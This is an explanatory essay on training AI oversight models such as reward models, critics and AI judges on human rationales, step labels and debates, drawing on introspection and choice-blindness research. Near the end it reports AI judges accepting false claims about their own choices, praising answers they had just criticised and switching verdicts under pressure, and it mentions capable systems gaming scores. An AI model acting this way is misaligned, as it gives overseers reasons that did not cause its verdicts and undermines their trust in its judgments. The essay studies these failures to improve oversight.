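# Training AI Oversight Models on Records of Human Deliberation

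## What oversight models are and what counts as a record of deliberation

An oversight model is an AI system that scores, criticises or judges the work of other AI systems. Developers use an oversight model to grade another model's attempts during training, and the grades steer what that model learns. After that model is released, an oversight model can also check its finished work, such as a change to a computer program, before anyone relies on it.

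Most oversight models learn from people, directly or indirectly. The simplest training data contain only verdicts, such as which of two answers a person chose. Some developers also record how the person reached the verdict, such as a mark on the step where a calculation goes wrong, a paragraph of reasons, or the transcript of an argument. They hope that a model trained on these records will learn the judgment behind them and apply it to new cases. It is still unclear whether this works, and the answer probably depends on the kind of record.

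The most obvious reason to give this work to models is volume. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. The work is also difficult. When OpenAI explained why it wanted to train critics, it pointed out that people struggle to find every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. A model that learns from their approval may then produce work that looks good but contains the errors they keep missing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that AI agents can act faster than a person can review. Human verdicts are also expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract for comparison data at about $500,000. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which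 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

What counts as good judgment in an oversight model depends partly on its job, so a good grader for training can be a poor reviewer after release. In training, Trębacz and colleagues want to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept false alarms. For the reviewer that engineers see, they deliberately chose to catch fewer mistakes in order to keep false alarms rare, since people stop using a tool that raises too many.

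### One annotation task

One example illustrates most of the distinctions that follow. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released 7,118 pairs of answers with people's verdicts, most of them with written reasons. In one case from its guidelines for annotators (the people who give the verdicts), a user asks for a list of four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, with lower-case letters as item markers, starting from D. One answer runs from "d" to "g" and suggests planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. The other runs from capital "D" to capital "G" and lists photosynthesis, respiration, exercise and forestation. It claims that faster respiration puts more oxygen into the air, although respiration consumes oxygen.

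The verdict is that the first answer is much better. The written reason begins with that verdict, followed by the points that the user wanted lower-case markers and that the losing answer gets respiration wrong and is not coherent.

In the real project, an annotator first rated each answer on five scales (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). The annotator then chose among six degrees of preference, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified the choice in free text. There was no option for a tie, but there was a seventh option for pairs in which both answers were hopeless. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Their raw agreement was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.878 after the team removed outlying votes, disputed pairs and near-ties,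 so the higher figure describes pairs on which people mostly agreed already.

Because the oxygen task comes from the guidelines, its reason shows what the team wanted annotators to write. Annotators' actual reasons may be worse.

### The types of oversight model

A reward model takes a request and one answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for better answers. For the oxygen task, it would read the request with each list in turn and produce two scores without explaining either.

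Two models related to the reward model suit problems that have a right answer. An outcome reward model takes in a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. It is trained only on whether final answers were right, so, as Lambert notes, its training does not capture errors in the reasoning that led to them. A process reward model takes the same input but scores each step, usually by predicting whether the step would be labelled correct, neutral or wrong. The label applies only to the step itself, and a correct step may not help solve the problem. The oxygen lists contain no chain of reasoning, but labelling each item separately would be similar to labelling steps, with the respiration and exercise items labelled wrong.

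A critic reads a piece of work and writes a critique of its faults, and sometimes its merits. The critique may be written for a person. For example, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code for the people grading it. People with its help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

A generative reward model combines the two functions. It takes a request and one or more answers, writes a critique, and then gives a verdict. "AI judge" is a looser term that often means an ordinary language model with instructions to judge and no special training. Lambert reprints one widely used set of instructions to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, ignore the answers' order and length, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Further training on that task turns such a judge into a generative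 reward model.

Sources disagree on whether writing first improves verdicts. Lambert says generative reward models score lower than ordinary ones on the standard tests. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) says they do better, because they can make better use of extra computation when judging. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got a further gain by training generative reward models on the same data as their ordinary ones, which supports the second view, at least for that dataset.

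### Learning a score from choices

An annotator who picks one of two answers has not given either of them a number. The standard way to get numbers out of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

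P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the first oxygen list at 2.0 and the second at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, that a person picks the first list. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice. The person picked the first list, so this penalty is about 0.20. If the two scores had been swapped, the probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the penalty 1.70, and training would have adjusted the scores much more strongly. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same result.

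The formula doesn't distinguish "much better" from "slightly better", and according to Lambert most developers discard the difference. Wang and colleagues kept it in one version of their HelpSteer2 reward model by multiplying the penalty by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

Neither version uses the reason for the verdict. A reward model that penalized capital letters and one that penalized false biology would fit the oxygen verdict equally well. Thousands of other pairs may distinguish the two models, but they may not if the same features keep appearing together. The assumption of a stable hidden strength is also doubtful. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have several dimensions that the score reduces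 to one.

### How a record enters training

Developers can use the written reason in two ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given texts word by word. The model receives the request and both oxygen lists, and training raises the probability it assigns to each next word of the annotator's reason. The model therefore learns to copy the annotator's phrasing and habits as well as the arguments.

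Researchers may also edit the text before training on it. In 57.6% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, only the first sentence stated which answer was better, as in the oxygen task. Wang and colleagues moved this statement to the end for the model they trained on reasons, so that the model would write its comparison before its verdict. They also dropped the 7.6% of reasons that contained no such statement. A model trained this way appears to reason towards a conclusion, even though most people who wrote the original texts stated their conclusion first and then defended it.

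In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own critique and verdict, usually several times for the same pair. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. In outcome-only training, the reward depends only on the verdict. A record of human deliberation can be used to score the critique as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gave no reward for a wrong verdict, a basic reward for a right one, and a bonus if the main arguments in the model's critique matched those in a human critique closely enough. On the oxygen task, a model that chose the first list for its friendly tone would get only the basic reward. A model that chose it for the lower-case letters and the error about respiration would also get the bonus, even if it worded those points differently from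 the human critique.

### What a deliberation record is

A deliberation record is any stored trace of how a person reached a judgment. An outcome label doesn't count because it records only the verdict, even when it includes a degree, such as "much better" rather than "better".

The word "person" excludes much recent work. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can train a judge on that. *JudgePanel* (2026) aims to build the deliberation of a panel of models into one small judge. In a controlled experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a reasoning judge needed access to a stronger judge model's internal reasoning during training to be effective. This is evidence that reasoning traces are useful, but it doesn't show whether people's traces would work as well.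 *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides step labels into human, automated and mixed. Automated labels may come from another model or from simulation, so only the labels people made count as records of deliberation.

A written rule differs from a record of deliberation because it tells a judge what to look for in every case, whereas a record concerns one case that somebody decided. Records can be used to write rules, such as a rubric, the list of criteria in a judge's instructions. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a procedure in which one model compares a judge's reasons for failing a text with the human rater's reasons, which are a deliberation record, and another then proposes a better rubric.

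The main kinds of record differ in who produces them, when, and for whom.

| Kind | Who produces it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | An annotator who checks a solution, usually a model's | During the check, one step at a time | Developers of process reward models |
| Written-out solutions | The person who solves the problem | During the work, often with tidying afterwards | Students, graders or developers |
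| Think-aloud transcripts | A person who talks while working | During the decision | Researchers |
| Rationales | The annotator who gave the verdict | Usually after the decision | Developers and quality checkers |
| Critiques | A reviewer of the work | During the review or just after it | The work's author, or developers |
| Debate transcripts | Two debaters, and sometimes a judge who asks questions | Before the judge decides | The judge |
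| Group discussions | Several people with a question to settle | Before and during the decision | One another |

Step labels, such as those in the PRM800K dataset, are a borderline case because each one is a small verdict. They count because together they show where in a solution the person found the fault. The five ratings that preceded the oxygen verdict also count for this reason, though they reveal much less.

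Annotators write rationales after they have decided, and for a reader, which affects what they write. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate each answer's helpfulness and then explain the rating. The explanation had to open with a set sentence stating how helpful the answer was, and to avoid phrases like "I think that". It could not include links that the annotator had used to check facts. These rules are sensible for producing uniform data, but they also remove the annotator's doubts and the search that may have settled the matter, which a reader would want in a record of how someone decided.

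In a debate, the judge makes the decision, and the transcript preserves what the judge read and asked beforehand. Debaters argue for assigned answers, so their speeches need not show how they came to believe anything. When the debaters are models, the transcript is a deliberation record only if a person judges, and the deliberation it records is that person's.

A judge's published opinion is a harder case. It counts as a long rationale, but the judge may have reached a decision before drafting it and writes for the losing party and the higher courts, so it may leave out the reasons that actually decided the case. It still counts because the definition is based on where a text comes from, whether or not the text is accurate.

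A rationale that a chatbot has polished still counts as a record of deliberation if the reasons are the annotator's. If the annotator typed "first one better" and the chatbot added the point about respiration, that reasoning is the chatbot's, even though it appears under the annotator's name. The finished text may look the same in both cases. The HelpSteer3 guidelines simply forbid annotators to copy AI-generated content.

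An annotator's click history is also a record. It shows which answer they opened first, how long they stayed and whether they changed a rating. It builds up during the decision, and nobody writes it for a reader. It could show that the annotator never scrolled as far as the claim about exercise, which they would be unlikely to admit in a rationale. But it contains no reasons, so a model could not learn from it what was wrong with the answer.

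## The argument that recorded deliberation passes on good judgment

The hope that a model can learn good judgment from records of deliberation rests on four premises:

1. **Fidelity:** the record shows the reasoning that produced the judgment.
2. **Quality:** that reasoning was careful and sound.
3. **Acquisition:** training on the record makes the model reason that way, instead of only sounding that way.
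4. **Reach:** the reasoning still works on cases the people never judged.

If all four premises are true, training on the records gives the model good judgment, even about new cases. The argument's supporters rarely set it out like this, and most concentrate on one or two of the premises, but any of the four can be false while the others are true.

### How each premise can fail

Suppose an experienced nurse notices that a patient's skin has turned grey and rightly calls a doctor. The chart has boxes only for temperature and blood pressure, so the nurse gives a slightly raised temperature as the reason. A trainee who learns from the charts will call doctors about mild fevers and miss the next grey patient. The nurse reasoned well and the trainee learned what the chart contained. Only fidelity failed, because the chart gave the wrong reason for the call. The nurse at least knew the real reason,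 whereas some people in experiments on choice blindness sincerely defend choices they never made.

Perfectly honest records of deliberation can still pass on poor judgment. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine an agent that learned from human thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and more faithful records would only make it better at animistic reasoning. Silver and Sutton argue that people got past such ideas by testing them against the world.

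An apprentice could memorise every opinion a judge ever wrote without acquiring the judge's good judgment. Given a new dispute, the apprentice writes an opinion with the right tone and precedents, but picks the winner based on a superficial resemblance to an old case. On familiar disputes, the verdicts are mostly right and the opinions look fine. One way to expose the problem is to alter a fact in a way that would have changed the judge's verdict, and see whether the apprentice's verdict changes too.

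Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a stranger failure in *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, so its successes never match anything the person does, but knocking the pile over matches the person 5% of the time. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time. Something similar could happen with written reasoning. A model that is too weak to find the flaw in a proof may still be able to copy a reviewer's phrasing, and supervised fine-tuning rewards it for doing so.

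Good judgment learned in one kind of work may not reach another. Suppose a building inspector has spent a whole career on wooden houses, keeps honest notes and uses good methods, and an apprentice learns to think the same way. If the city then sends the apprentice to inspect a suspension bridge, tapping beams and looking for damp will not reveal a worn steel cable. Reach matters especially for oversight models, because developers want them partly for work that people cannot judge well.

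If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. They are probably not independent, since an annotator who thinks carefully may also write more honestly, so the actual chance could be higher.

### Ought's case for supervising process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) explained why their non-profit research lab, Ought, wanted to train AI systems on how to do a task instead of on results. One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although they had not seen very similar telescopes succeed.

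Ought's method was to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, then collect human demonstrations or feedback for each. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, one part of the system might check whether a study was a randomised trial, and another whether its participants resembled that person.

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for supervising a system's reasoning process rather than its results. Some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, don't produce results in time to learn from them. When results are available, a capable system will eventually find ways to raise its score without doing what people wanted.

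Breaking up the task mainly supports the reach premise. If a long problem consists of short steps that people do well, nobody has to judge the whole problem. Breaking it up may also make acquisition easier to check, since each part has a narrow job. But the quality premise then depends on people already knowing which steps a good answer needs. Ought's essay calls its own procedure for the iron question "far from a great process".

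It also concedes that history favours the other side, and calls this "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Early vision and language systems had a more explicit structure, but systems optimised as a whole performed much better and replaced them. Even a well-structured system will usually score higher on a measure if developers train all its parts together for it, but the parts then gradually lose their separate meanings.

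Ought applied the idea in Elicit, a research assistant whose architecture it described in 2022 as based on supervising reasoning processes. In September 2023, Ought announced that Elicit had become a separate company, that most of Ought's staff had moved there, and that it expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years (Ought, 2023). Elicit reported that more than 200,000 researchers used the product each month. That shows demand, but it is weak evidence that supervising Elicit's reasoning improved its judgment.

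People continued to develop the idea after Ought stopped working on it. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it from Christiano and Ought to the writer Holden Karnofsky, and notes that it is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". As the name suggests, that version relies much more on an overseer's approval of each step than on copying people's reasoning.

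### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more direct test, the Visible Thoughts Project (MIRI, 2021). Its hypothesis was that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them more understandable, and perhaps more capable. The project depended on the fidelity and acquisition premises, although good judgment was not its stated aim.

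MIRI wanted text adventure games in which the author recorded the thoughts behind each passage. In its example, a player at a magical academy hears a shout. According to the author's notes, a fire mage called Morven has found a zombie. The player's roommate recognises the voice but does not know about the zombie, so he says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

In its announcement, MIRI distinguished these notes from explanations written afterward, because the thoughts were meant to help construct the story. MIRI planned to train one mode of a model to write the next thought, and another to write the next passage from the story so far and that thought. It could then edit a thought to test whether the model had learned to use the thoughts. If the edited thought was that the roommate knew about the zombie, the next passage should change accordingly.

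Each game was to have about 1,000 steps, with around 250 words of thoughts per step. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write one game, and that the full set of about 100 would take 20 author-years. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and another $1 million for 100 more. Even so, Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for the safety plans that depend on human-like thoughts in AI. He mainly wanted evidence about whether such thoughts were possible.

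MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was shutting down. MIRI had hoped to build a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could run an organisation to produce it, but wrote that "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also advanced. The closure shows that faithful records are hard to collect at scale, but it doesn't settle whether the original hypothesis is right.

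### Christiano's person with unlimited help

Christiano's HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about ideal deliberation. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. If someone asks him whether a large change to a program is safe, he can ask the machine what each part does. Each imitated Hugh can pass smaller questions to further copies, so no copy has to think for long.

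Christiano considered this the best available precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment. He expected good results only if Hugh was prudent and wise. A very cautious Hugh might make the whole system less capable.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned a version of this idea into a training procedure. A person receives a question, asks the current model smaller questions, reads its replies and gives a final answer. The developers record all these decisions and train a second model, the predictor, to imitate them. The predictor then takes the person's place and produces many more answers, from which the main model learns.

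The main model learns only from questions and final answers, so it "might end up solving the task in a totally different way". Only the predictor has to learn how the person divides up a problem. The acquisition premise is therefore less demanding, and the record of deliberation becomes a way to produce better verdicts.

The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Learning how to divide these problems took tens of thousands of examples, compared with tens of millions for learning the tasks directly from correct answers. But the experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the results provide no evidence about whether people can divide real problems well.

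Copying people also seems safe, because a perfect copy would never do anything the person wouldn't do. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation learning against arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, but a harmless imitator could still be a poor judge.

### What full reasoning adds in theory

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares an apprentice who sees only a master mathematician's finished results with one who also sees the false starts and abandoned approaches. The paper models this as learning a fixed rule that produces a chain of symbols, each depending on everything before it, with the last symbol as the answer. The number of examples the learner needs can grow in proportion to the chain's length if it sees only answers, but has an upper limit that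 does not depend on length if it sees whole chains, provided the set of possible rules is not too rich.

This result is strong evidence in favour of records, but it assumes much of what the larger argument has to establish. Fidelity is assumed because the chain shown is exactly the one that produced the answer, and quality is assumed because that answer counts as correct by definition. The test questions also come from the same source as the training questions, so the result doesn't test the harder kind of reach, to questions from a different source.

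Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, consider computing time as well as the number of examples. For some rules, the answers alone contain enough information to learn the rule, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can do so. Seeing the chains of reasoning makes the problem easy. This advantage can disappear if the chains come from two sources that always agree on the right answer but reach it by different routes. That can happen even when every chain is labelled with its source, if it is hard to predict which source handled which question. This matters for annotation projects because they usually employ many people. Joshi and colleagues also found cases where a small set of chains from one source is enough, but a much larger unsorted mixture is not.

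### The case for training on verdicts alone

The rival view is that records are unnecessary and may hold a model back. What people write down is a small and flawed sample of possible reasoning. Reinforcement learning can reward any approach that ends in the right verdict, including ones nobody has written down. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, argues that copying human reasoning limits a model's performance and keeps it from finding better, non-human ways to reason.

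Silver and Sutton also think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought. They point to AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

A model may also be able to learn how a person reasons from their verdicts alone, without a record of their deliberation. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model that favours simple explanations, and learns to imitate human decisions, should come to approximate the process that produced them. The post presents this as a danger, because that process includes planning.

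Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) also support this mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They compared scoring every step of a solution with giving the whole solution a single total, and showed how to estimate the step scores from the totals, as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only totals. Their error bound implies that, other things equal, the number of scored solutions sufficient for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps, so solutions twice as long would require up to eight times as many. The data must also cover the steps that a better model would take.

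This weakens the case for paying people to mark individual steps. It doesn't show that the reasoning is unnecessary, because the learner still sees every step and lacks only the separate scores. The result is also about the amount of data, while the difficulty Joshi and colleagues identified is computational.

Reinforcement learning may also need some reasoning to start from. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models that had to determine whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. When long demonstrations were scarce, models trained only to copy failed on new strings, but they succeeded after reinforcement learning was added. This result favours adding reinforcement learning over copying alone, but the training data still contained a few demonstrations, and AlphaProof also had human proofs.

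A more serious difficulty for the rival view is that reinforcement learning needs a source of correct verdicts. A computer can check a numerical answer or run a program's tests. If a person supplies the verdict instead, reinforcement learning rewards whatever that person approves of, including mistakes. Silver and Sutton accept this and add that human ratings limit an agent, because it cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They would use measured consequences, such as exam results, but for the decades-long forecasts that concerned Ought, those consequences come too late to use. DeepSeek itself resorted to reward models for general requests. The rival view is therefore most convincing where automatic checks exist, which is where developers least need an oversight model.

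### Records as evidence about verdicts

Even if a model learns nothing from copying a record of deliberation, mistakes in the written reasons can help identify wrong verdicts. Suppose that 80 of every 100 verdicts are right, and that the written reason contains a factual mistake for 10% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones. That gives 8 right and 10 wrong verdicts with mistaken reasons. Verdicts with mistaken reasons are therefore right 44% of the time, compared with 88% for the rest. A developer could recheck the verdicts with mistaken reasons and train an ordinary reward model on the results, without including the reasons.

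These numbers are invented, but the method works as long as mistakes in the reasons correlate with mistakes in the verdicts, even if the stated reasons didn't produce the verdicts. An annotator who makes up a poor justification afterwards may also have read the answers carelessly, so the justification would still be a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong.

Hanneke and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this more modest use. Their learner sees the chains only during training and is tested only on its final answers, so it doesn't have to reason as the master did. But a record used as evidence in this way can only improve verdicts that people have already given, not supply verdicts on work that nobody has judged.

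## Whether a written reason shows how the annotator decided

The fidelity premise requires that an annotator's written reason be the one that produced the verdict. Psychologists have tested this kind of claim since the 1970s, mostly on shoppers and students. People identify the causes of their choices less reliably than they think they do, but their accuracy depends a lot on when researchers ask them and what they ask.

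### Explaining a choice afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented as a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was the best quality and explained why. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had influenced their choice, virtually everyone said it had not.

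Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by searching their memory for the cause. Better fabric is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, unlike the pair's position on the right. In another of their studies, students read a scene from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the scene without it predicted much the same effect, so the first group's reports were no more accurate than the second group's guesses.

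The theory also predicts that people will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An annotator who rejects a solution because it gives seven times eight as 54 can probably report that reason accurately, but one influenced by an answer's friendly tone may not be able to. In a third study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version rated his accent and appearance as more irritating and said that these had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had lowered the ratings. Annotators could make the same mistake by marking down the correctness of an answer whose tone they dislike, then giving correctness as the reason.

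Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in general. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects to the stockings case on the grounds that the psychological causes of a decision are not the same as the decision process itself. On this view, a shopper could know that she compared the pairs and settled on the last one without knowing why it seemed best. This may defend introspection, but developers still have a problem, because a cause the annotator didn't notice can bias the verdict.

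The stockings experiment also can't identify which shoppers were influenced by position, since some would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and at most 26% including those they mentioned later. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

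In an experiment on choosing between photographs of faces, participants were sometimes handed the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Some of their explanations could only be about the rejected face. Others could only be about the face they had chosen, as when someone praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between these explanations and explanations of real choices, so a sincere tone is poor evidence that a stated reason is the real one.

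Choice blindness occurs with food and drink as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) found that shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants were too polite to object. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people miss false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on misplaced trust.

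### Reports made during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that these failures come largely from the way researchers ask. People working on a problem hold what they are attending to in short-term memory and can say it aloud with little extra effort. If someone asks them later why they did something, that information may be gone, or the answer may never have been in their minds, so they have to infer it. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, participants stated their rule on every trial and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408.

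No one could have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's studies from memory. For example, a student who has read only one version of a scene can't remember how the other version would have felt. The usual question to annotators, why one answer is better, has a similar problem because it prompts them to argue about the answers instead of recalling how they decided.

People who think aloud tend to fall silent when a task becomes difficult, and they leave out steps that practice has made automatic. A think-aloud record of an expert's judgment is therefore most likely to miss the steps the expert has practised most. Ericsson and Simon also mention a 1972 study in which people censored their ideas more when writing than when speaking, so typed rationales may leave out doubts and half-formed objections.

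Explanations given afterwards can still be accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each with nine listed attributes, such as size or quality of plot. The participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw the same choices, and earned bonuses for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices. So participants probably had some knowledge of how they had chosen beyond what they could infer from their own behaviour.

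This is good evidence that people have some insight into how they make decisions, but the conditions were favourable. Participants could see the attributes and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. They also summarised 100 choices, whereas a rationale explains one. An annotation project could copy this design by asking annotators, after a batch of pairs, how much correctness, length and tone had affected their choices. These reports might be more accurate than the written reasons, but they wouldn't show what was wrong with any particular answer.

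### Swapped answers in an annotation task

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiment to the work annotators do for reward models. Fifty people from an online recruitment service each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, it was the answer they had rejected. The other answer was no longer visible, and there was no "A" or "B" label to reveal the swap.

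Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and all 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 people. Nine others did not object at the time but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also classified the justifications by which answer they fitted.

| Justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | The participant says that this isn't the answer they selected |
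| Fits the original answer | 69 | Praises details about Columbus that only the original contains |
| Fits the swapped answer | 42 | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer contains |
| Generic | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose between two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The answer they chose explained that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning, that people had associated the planet with the Devil, and that Lucifer may have got the name this way. The page where they justified their choice instead showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and cited the point about brightness.

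That point cannot explain the choice, since it wasn't in the chosen answer. It also defends the swapped answer poorly, because being bright does not explain how the Devil got the name. If a developer stored this justification with the original verdict, a model trained on the pair would learn to praise an answer for something it doesn't contain, even if the verdict was sound.

Wu emphasises that participants missed 91% of the swaps, but the types of justification they gave matter more for fidelity. Of the 111 justifications that were neither objections nor generic remarks, 69 (62%) fitted the original answer. Most people who gave a specific reason were therefore describing the answer they had chosen, even with a different one in front of them. They had retained something of the original comparison, although a reason can fit the chosen answer without having caused the choice. The generic remarks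 are a separate problem because they contain almost nothing for a model to learn.

The 42 justifications that fitted the swapped answer show that people can produce a reason by finding something to praise in whatever text is in front of them. In a normal annotation project, where nobody swaps answers, the same habit would produce a reason that fits the chosen answer, and a developer could not distinguish it from one the annotator remembered. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens without a swap.

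There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the rate of missed swaps, calculated as if the 200 trials were independent. They came from only 50 people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Language models classified the justifications, though Wu reports that all the classifications by content were checked manually.

A more serious objection is that the swap may test memory more than reasoning. Someone could compare two unfamiliar texts carefully, choose one for a good reason, and then forget which wording belonged to which. But a reason written afterwards also relies on memory, so this objection is mostly a reason to keep both answers visible, as Wu acknowledges professional annotation tools often do. Participants may also have cared little about many of the pairs. They agreed with the dataset's existing verdicts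 only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. Annotators might notice far more swaps if one answer contained an obvious mistake.

### The same test on AI judges

If people's explanations are unreliable, a developer might ask AI judges for explanations instead. Wu tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a pilot, one model called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as clear and relevant after being told it had chosen it.

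The models' earlier replies stayed in the conversation, so a model could detect a false attribution by rereading them. Wu therefore repeated the test with a first reply that contained only the choice. Four models then accepted significantly more false attributions. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six of the fifteen models still made almost no mistakes, and one improved. Wu's abstract describes a rise from near zero to over 50%, which fits DeepSeek-R1 much better than the group as a whole.

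Wu concludes that some models were matching the new message against their earlier text, while others went back to the answers. The human participants had no written note of their choice, so this doesn't mean the models are better at introspection than people. A model could remember its choice perfectly and still give a reason that played no part in it. All fifteen models are now behind the leading ones, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between remembering a choice and knowing what caused it.

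Most of the models that resisted a calm misstatement of their choice changed their answer under pressure. When the next message correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time, among the thirteen models for which Wu ran this condition correctly. If a judge can argue fluently for either answer, a good argument gives a developer little reason to trust its verdict.

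### Causes and justifications

The evidence so far is about whether a stated reason caused the verdict, which is a separate question from whether it is a good reason for the verdict. A reason is causal if the annotator would probably have decided otherwise without it. A reason is justifying if it is true and supports the verdict, whether or not the annotator had thought of it when deciding.

In the oxygen task, an annotator might reject the second list at a glance because of its capital letters, and only notice the error about respiration when writing the rationale. The error is a good reason to reject the list, but it didn't cause the verdict. Another annotator might choose an answer because it is longer and honestly say so. That reason did cause the choice, but length alone doesn't make an answer better.

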